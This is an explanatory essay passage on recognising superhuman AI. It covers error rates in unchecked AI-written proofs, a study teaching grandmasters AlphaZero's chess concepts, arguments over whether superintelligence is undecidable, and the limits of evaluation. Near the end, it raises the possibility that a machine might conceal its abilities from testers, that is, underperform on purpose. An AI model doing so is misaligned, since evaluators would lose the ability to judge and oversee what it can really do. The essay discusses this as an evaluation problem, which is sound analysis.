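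Andrew Sutherland of MIT expected most of the results to be correct or repairable, but thought some of the unchecked proofs would contain errors, possibly serious ones. Mathematicians could estimate how many by drawing thirty of the unchecked manuscripts at random and studying them carefully. If one in ten manuscripts contained a serious error, the chance of finding none in thirty would be 0.9³⁰, or about 4%. Finding none would therefore be good evidence that the rate of serious errors was below a tenth. The sample would have to be random, though, and Buzzard's thirty all came from one field.

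It was much easier to recognise that the model could do difficult mathematics than to sort good papers from bad ones. A checked proof of a theorem that experts had failed to prove is evidence of unusual ability, and three withdrawn papers don't change that. Someone who wants to use an unchecked result has weaker evidence that it is correct, because the model's successes elsewhere don't guarantee that proof.

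### Teaching grandmasters what AlphaZero had learned

A check can show that a machine has knowledge people lack without revealing what that knowledge is. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) tested whether people could learn some of it. They extracted concepts from AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself, and tried to teach them to four of the world's best players.

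AlphaZero's network turns each chess position into long lists of numbers. It also explores many possible continuations and picks the one it prefers. Schut and colleagues compared the preferred continuation with poorer ones that the program had rejected. They looked for a set of weights *v*, with as few non-zero entries as possible, such that

*v* · *z*⁺ ≥ *v* · *z*⁻

at every step, where *z*⁺ is the list of numbers for a position in the preferred line and *z*⁻ the list for the matching position in a rejected one. The dot means multiplying each number by its weight and adding up the results. The weights then represent something that the good line has more of, which the researchers call a concept. For plans that avoid something bad, they reversed the inequality.

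Most of the candidate concepts were useless for teaching, so the researchers filtered them twice. First, they took an earlier version of AlphaZero that agreed with the final version on the best move in fewer than 20% of a concept's positions, trained it on some of those positions and tested it on others. This stage removed 97.6% of the concepts. They then removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts because patterns from human games could describe them as well as patterns from AlphaZero's own games.

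The four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, first tried to solve puzzles based on the surviving concepts. They then studied AlphaZero's solutions, without any explanation in words, and tried new puzzles on the same concepts. A solution counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

| Grandmaster | Before studying the solutions | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
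| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Their combined score rose from 13 out of 52 (25%) to 24 out of 51 (47%). They improved on eight of the thirteen concepts, did equally well on three and did worse on two.

In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero first moved it two squares further, which tempted Black to attack it with a pawn, and then retreated to the square the grandmaster had chosen. This took two moves instead of one, but Black's pawn move left a weakness near the king. Several moves later, White could give up the queen for a bishop and a knight and still come out ahead, a sacrifice that would have lost without the weakness. The grandmaster knew each of these ideas separately but had not thought of combining them.

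This is encouraging evidence that people can learn some superhuman knowledge from examples, though Schut and colleagues call it only a proof of concept. Four players is a small sample, and the later puzzles may have been easier. The players may also have learned only to look for strange moves. A second group of grandmasters who studied unrelated AlphaZero games would have helped rule this out. The researchers did make such a comparison when they taught the earlier version of the program.

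The filtering also means that the results can't show how much of AlphaZero's knowledge people could learn. Many of the discarded concepts were familiar or applied to only one position, so the 97.6% doesn't measure how much is beyond human understanding. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2025) gives some reason for caution. In another chess network of grandmaster strength, human concepts such as control of the centre could be detected with up to 85% accuracy in the early layers, but only 50–65% in the deeper ones. The paper calls the deeper layers "alien", which is too strong as a claim about what people could ever understand, because a method that looks for human concepts will miss new ones that a grandmaster might learn.

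### Whether superintelligence is undecidable

Some computer scientists see a logical obstacle to recognising superintelligence. Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2016), in *Superintelligence cannot be contained*, warned that "we may not even know when superintelligent machines have arrived". They relied on a theorem that Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953. It concerns properties of what programs compute, and excludes those that all programs have or that none do. For any other such property, no program can determine of every possible program whether it has the property. Applied to superintelligence, the reasoning goes like this:

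1. Suppose a testing program T could tell, for every program, whether it was superintelligent.
2. Take any program P, and some program S that really is superintelligent. Write a program Q that runs P first and, if P ever stops, goes on to behave exactly like S.
3. If P stops, Q is superintelligent. If P never stops, Q never gets round to doing anything intelligent.
4. T's verdict on Q would therefore reveal whether P stops. No program can determine this for every P, so T cannot exist.

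Fox (2024), in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, argues that this use of the theorem is mistaken. Rice's theorem covers properties that depend only on a program's answers, not on how it reaches them. Superintelligence probably depends on speed as well. Fox points out that a chatbot that took a year over each reply would seem less intelligent, however good the replies, and that a superintelligence has to beat people at fast chess too. If speed matters, step 3 fails, because Q might run P for a century before doing anything clever. Fox doesn't prove that superintelligence is decidable, and he shows that some properties the theorem doesn't cover are also undecidable. He concludes that the question stays open until someone defines superintelligence more exactly.

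A tester could settle the question if a superintelligence were defined as any program that beats a stated human score on each of 10,000 listed tasks, with an hour allowed per task and an automatic scoring rule for each. The tester would run the program on each task and check the scores. This procedure always finishes, and it works for every program, including Q.

Even without such a definition, a property can be undecidable in general and still be easy to recognise in particular cases. CSER's *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from a Cambridge centre that studies threats to humanity, draws an analogy with mathematics, where people can prove Pythagoras' theorem even though no procedure can prove or refute every statement. Rice's theorem also applies to the property of adding numbers correctly, but people can still recognise a working calculator. T would have to be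 right about every possible program, whereas evaluators only have to judge a particular machine. They also don't need certainty, since repeated success at hard and varied tasks can leave very little doubt.

Alfonseca and colleagues anticipated part of this reply. They assumed that a superintelligence could run any program, so predicting it would mean predicting every program. CSER answers that engineers could build a machine that doesn't run arbitrary programs. It adds that a person with pencil and paper can also run any program in principle, yet this doesn't make people unpredictable in principle.

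### When checking is as hard as doing the work

The practical obstacles are more serious. Chess suited the AlphaZero study partly because, as Schut and colleagues note, an idea's usefulness is easier to confirm in chess than at the frontiers of science or medicine. If a machine recommended a pension reform on the grounds that people would be better off in forty years, evaluators could not quickly calculate whether this was true, even if they agreed on what "better off" meant. Even after waiting forty years, they would not know what would have happened without the reform.

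They could ask the machine for related predictions that fall due next year. A good record would justify some trust in the long-term forecast, but less if that forecast depends on things the short-term predictions don't test. They could also ask a rival machine to look for flaws. A flaw that takes a superhuman mind to find may be easy to confirm once someone points it out, like the sign error in OpenAI's manuscripts. This fails if both machines make the same mistake, or if the explanation of the flaw is too hard to check.

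Tests also provide better evidence of what a machine can do than of what it can't. A machine that factors a 600-digit number has certainly found the factors somehow, but one that fails may lack the ability, have misunderstood the question, or be concealing what it can do. The Kpelle farmers sorted objects in the expected way only when the researchers asked how a fool would do it, and evaluators might not think of the corresponding question for a machine. People could therefore miss a superintelligence that did not show its abilities, even if each ability would have been easy to recognise.

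Measurement also becomes harder as machines improve. Evaluators can rate a machine by how long skilled people take to do the tasks it completes 50% of the time. Rating a better machine this way requires people to do longer tasks.

Suppose machines can do tasks that take skilled people 30 hours, and this length doubles every four months. It would reach 2,000 hours, roughly a working year, after about six doublings, or two years. Evaluators could easily spend that long designing a set of year-long tasks, paying skilled people to finish them and marking the results. They could see that the newest machines were too capable for their existing tasks to measure, but it would be much harder to say by how much.
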